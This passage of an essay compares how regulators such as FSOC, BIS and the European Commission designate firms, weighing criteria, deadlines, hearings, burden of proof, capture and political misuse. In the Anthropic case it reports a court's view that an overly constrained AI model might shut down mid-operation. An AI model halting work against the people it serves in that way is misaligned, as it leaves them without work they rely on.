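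A regulator can be more precise, but a precise criterion becomes another threshold for firms to stay under. If it announces that it will review any lender above €8 billion that gets more than 20% of its funding overnight, a lender at €9.9 billion can avoid review by cutting its overnight funding from 30% to 19%, which also makes it safer. If the regulator had announced only the €8 billion figure, the lender could have avoided review by selling loans for a week in December. Precise guidance therefore does least damage when it uses measures that a firm can improve only by reducing the danger it poses.

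Guidance also has to last, and FSOC has changed its guidance too often for a company to rely on it when planning ten years ahead. While guidance is in force, a court may hold the regulator to it, as MetLife's victory shows. In the Illumina case, the Commission published its guidance on the new referral policy in March 2021, about six months after the companies announced their deal.

Deadlines may do more than criteria to make these powers predictable. Italy's authority can't call in a deal more than six months after it closes, so a buyer knows when the deal is safe from review. Section 113 sets no such deadline for a lender at €9.9 billion. Regulators could offer similar certainty by telling any firm that asks whether they plan to review it, and by standing by a "no" for two years unless the facts change.

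The defenders' reply is therefore partly right. Most firms can tell from published criteria that they are unlikely to be of interest, which helps the 50 Irish buyers a good deal. Criteria are much less help to the few firms close to the line, which have the most at stake, and no help to a chip maker facing letters that BIS issues without published criteria.

### Speed and the right to be heard

BIS can impose a licence requirement in a day, while FSOC took 17 months to designate MetLife, probably because MetLife had a hearing and Nvidia, which faced a BIS requirement, did not. A hearing lets a firm correct the regulator's mistakes, but any danger continues in the meantime.

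Let *r* be the chance that a designation made without a hearing would be wrong, *s* the share of such errors that a hearing would catch, and *E* the cost of an error. Let the hearing last *t* months, and let each month of delay do harm *d* if the designation is right. A hearing is worth holding if

*r* × *s* × *E* > (1 − *r*) × *t* × *d*.

With *r* at 20%, *s* at 50% and *E* at €100 million, the hearing is worth €10 million. If it takes three months and delay costs €2 million a month, the expected cost is €4.8 million, so the regulator should hold the hearing first. If the firm would use those months to ship as much stock as possible, and delay therefore costs €20 million a month, the expected cost is €48 million, so the regulator should act first.

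US courts weigh similar factors when they decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. A 1976 Supreme Court test lists them: the firm's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an August 2026 ruling by the appeals court in Washington on the Pentagon's decision to list Hesai as a "Chinese military company". Before applying such a label, the government must notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply, unless it can show a specific need for urgency. One accepted reason is that a suspected terrorist group would move its money before the government could freeze it.

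Nvidia could not easily have used that rule against the H20 letter, because customers can stock up on chips before a ban, much as suspects can move their money before a freeze. Hesai's case also depended on the label's damage to its reputation and its loss of access to government contracts. The H20 letter concerned one chip and did not label Nvidia an enemy.

In practice, the right to reply takes little time. Apple answered the Commission's preliminary findings on iPadOS 35 days after receiving them, and FSOC gives a company 30 days to ask for a hearing. Most of the remaining time in both cases went on gathering and analysing evidence, which a careful regulator would have to do anyway. Speed and fairness conflict only when a month's delay would do serious harm. Even then, a regulator can act first and hear the company immediately afterwards, as section 113 allows FSOC to do in an emergency,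 although BIS has no duty to hear companies after it acts.

A court appeal can take too long to replace an early reply. Agence Europe's *DMA* (2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 the General Court annulled the Commission's designation of Meta's Marketplace, an online service for buying and selling goods. The designation relied on the DMA's size thresholds rather than Article 3(8), but appeals under Article 3(8) go to the same court. The ruling came almost 33 months after the decision. By then the Commission had lifted the designation, in April 2025, because Marketplace had too few business users. PwC's *Digital Markets Act* notes that the court judges a decision on the facts at the time it was made, so a firm whose circumstances have changed needs a separate way to have its designation lifted. If an AI model stays near the front for only a few months, a judgment after 33 months would come too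 late to have much practical effect.

### When the burden of proof is too heavy

Another way to protect firms is to make the regulator prove more. This reduces mistaken designations, but it also makes each case more expensive and less likely to succeed, and at some point the regulator stops bringing cases.

Suppose a justified designation would be worth 50 to the public. If a case costs the regulator 10 and has a 90% chance of surviving in court, its expected benefit is 45, so the regulator should bring it. If a stricter rule raises the cost to 35 and lowers the chance of success to 60%, the expected benefit falls to 30. That is less than the cost, so the regulator doesn't bring the case, even though the firm is as dangerous as before.

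The compulsory site visit for farms is the clearest example of procedure limiting designations, and it helps explain why agencies designate so few. The effect is less certain for FSOC, which also designated no firms under its looser 2023 guidance.

Much of the difficulty arises because the firm holds the evidence. A legislator can require the firm to hand it over and still leave the regulator to prove its case. The AI Act does roughly this, since the Commission can fine a developer for refusing to provide information but must itself show that a model below the threshold belongs in the tier. That seems better than a higher burden of proof. An early right to reply also seems better, since it catches some of the mistakes a higher burden would catch and adds about a month.

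### Industry pressure not to designate

Capture can lead to too few designations, lenient treatment of domestic firms, or the designation of firms that a government dislikes. A safeguard against one of these problems can worsen another.

Pressure not to designate is hard to detect, because a regulator that gives in usually does nothing. FSOC's idle designations committee and the industry's support for stricter guidance are consistent with capture, but also with an honest belief that no company was dangerous enough to designate.

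A right to petition addresses this, and on the Charles River it helped produce a designation that EPA had failed to finish on its own. Extending the right to other regimes would let competitors use it too. With such a right, Microsoft could have petitioned the Commission to designate Google Cloud, and the Commission would have had to explain why it had left out the third-largest provider. Microsoft's motive would have been commercial, but a rival often knows the market better than the regulator.

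Petitions take up staff time, however. If campaigners and rivals sent the Commission's 36-person AI unit 20 petitions a year, and each took one person two months to answer, the work would occupy more than three of its staff. An already stretched agency might then review fewer models on its own initiative.

The AI Act instead lets only the scientific panel send a formal alert. Independent experts are less likely than a rival to waste the unit's time, and they can spot a capable model that no campaign group has noticed. But the Commission doesn't have to answer an alert, so a captured Commission could ignore one as easily as it could ignore the model, though no alert has yet tested this. Requiring the Commission to publish a reasoned answer within, say, three months would give alerts some of the force of a petition while still letting only the panel send them.

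### Protection of national champions

A regulator may also spare a firm because it is domestic. Of the six regimes, only the Basel rules for banks have a safeguard designed to prevent this. They require a home supervisor that wants a lower charge to meet a stricter standard of proof.

There is little evidence that it works, and it does not stop a supervisor from protecting a bank by keeping quiet. The Committee could fix much of this problem by requiring the home supervisor to explain publicly each year why it had not added any bank within ten points of the cut-off. This would take little work, because few banks are that close.

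A regulator can also show favouritism by burdening foreign firms. All three services that the Commission has designated under Article 3(8) belong to American companies. This could be because the Commission is shielding European rivals, or because Europe has no tablet system or cloud provider of comparable importance. The Commission's published reasons help distinguish the two explanations, because readers can check whether the same reasons would apply equally to a European company. Readers can't make this check for services that the Commission never investigates, because it gives no reasons for those.

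### Political use against disfavoured firms

Two American courts have disagreed over whether the government used designation to punish a critic. In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws meant to protect government systems from sabotage or manipulation. No threshold was involved, but the department used its judgement to single out one firm. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under one of the laws. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had skipped steps that the statute required.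 On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

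The courts disagreed about retaliation, so the case is not settled proof of political misuse. Part of the disagreement was about the legal test. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a technology trade association's critique, explains that the majority looked at what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. A test that ignores motive is useful against threshold avoidance, because the regulator need not prove that a firm meant to stay below the threshold. In a security law, however, the same test may cover both a saboteur and a supplier that openly enforces its contract.

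Written reasons were a real safeguard in Lin's court. The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Lin could compare that warning with undisputed evidence that the company has no access to its models once they are deployed. Anthropic saw the reasoning only after it sued, and Lin thought the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the department had asked. The appeals court held that national security judgements called for more deference, so how much written reasons protect a firm depends on the judge. They offer little protection if nobody outside the agency may examine them closely, and recipients of export letters have even less to rely on.

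Multi-member votes guard against misuse by a single official. FSOC needs votes from seven of its ten members, including the Treasury Secretary, to designate a firm. Suppose members vote independently, and each has a 30% chance of supporting an unjustified designation. One official acting alone would approve it 30% of the time, but the council would approve it less than 1% of the time. But if each member has a 60% chance of supporting a justified but contested designation, the council approves it only about 29% of the time. The voting rule that protects firms from political attack therefore also helps an industry that wants no designations, because the industry can block one by persuading four members, or just the Secretary.

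The president also appoints most of the council, and if its members all follow the White House, ten votes protect a firm no better than one. FSOC's record on independence is mixed. Two members voted against designating Prudential and one against designating MetLife, but the council released AIG and Prudential only after the administration had changed.

Expiry dates limit the damage from a bad decision, whatever its motive. The list of systemically important banks comes closest to having one, because the authorities draw it up again each November. Under most of the other powers, a designation lasts until the regulator ends it. FSOC's yearly review led to releases, but each required a two-thirds vote, which an unpopular company might not get.

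An automatic expiry would reverse that difficulty. If AIG's designation had lapsed each year unless two-thirds of FSOC renewed it, the Treasury Secretary could have freed the company by withholding one vote, without having to defend the release. When a decision followed a long investigation and a hearing, a review with published reasons is therefore safer than expiry. Expiry suits an export letter much better, because BIS hasn't had to justify the letter to anyone outside government.
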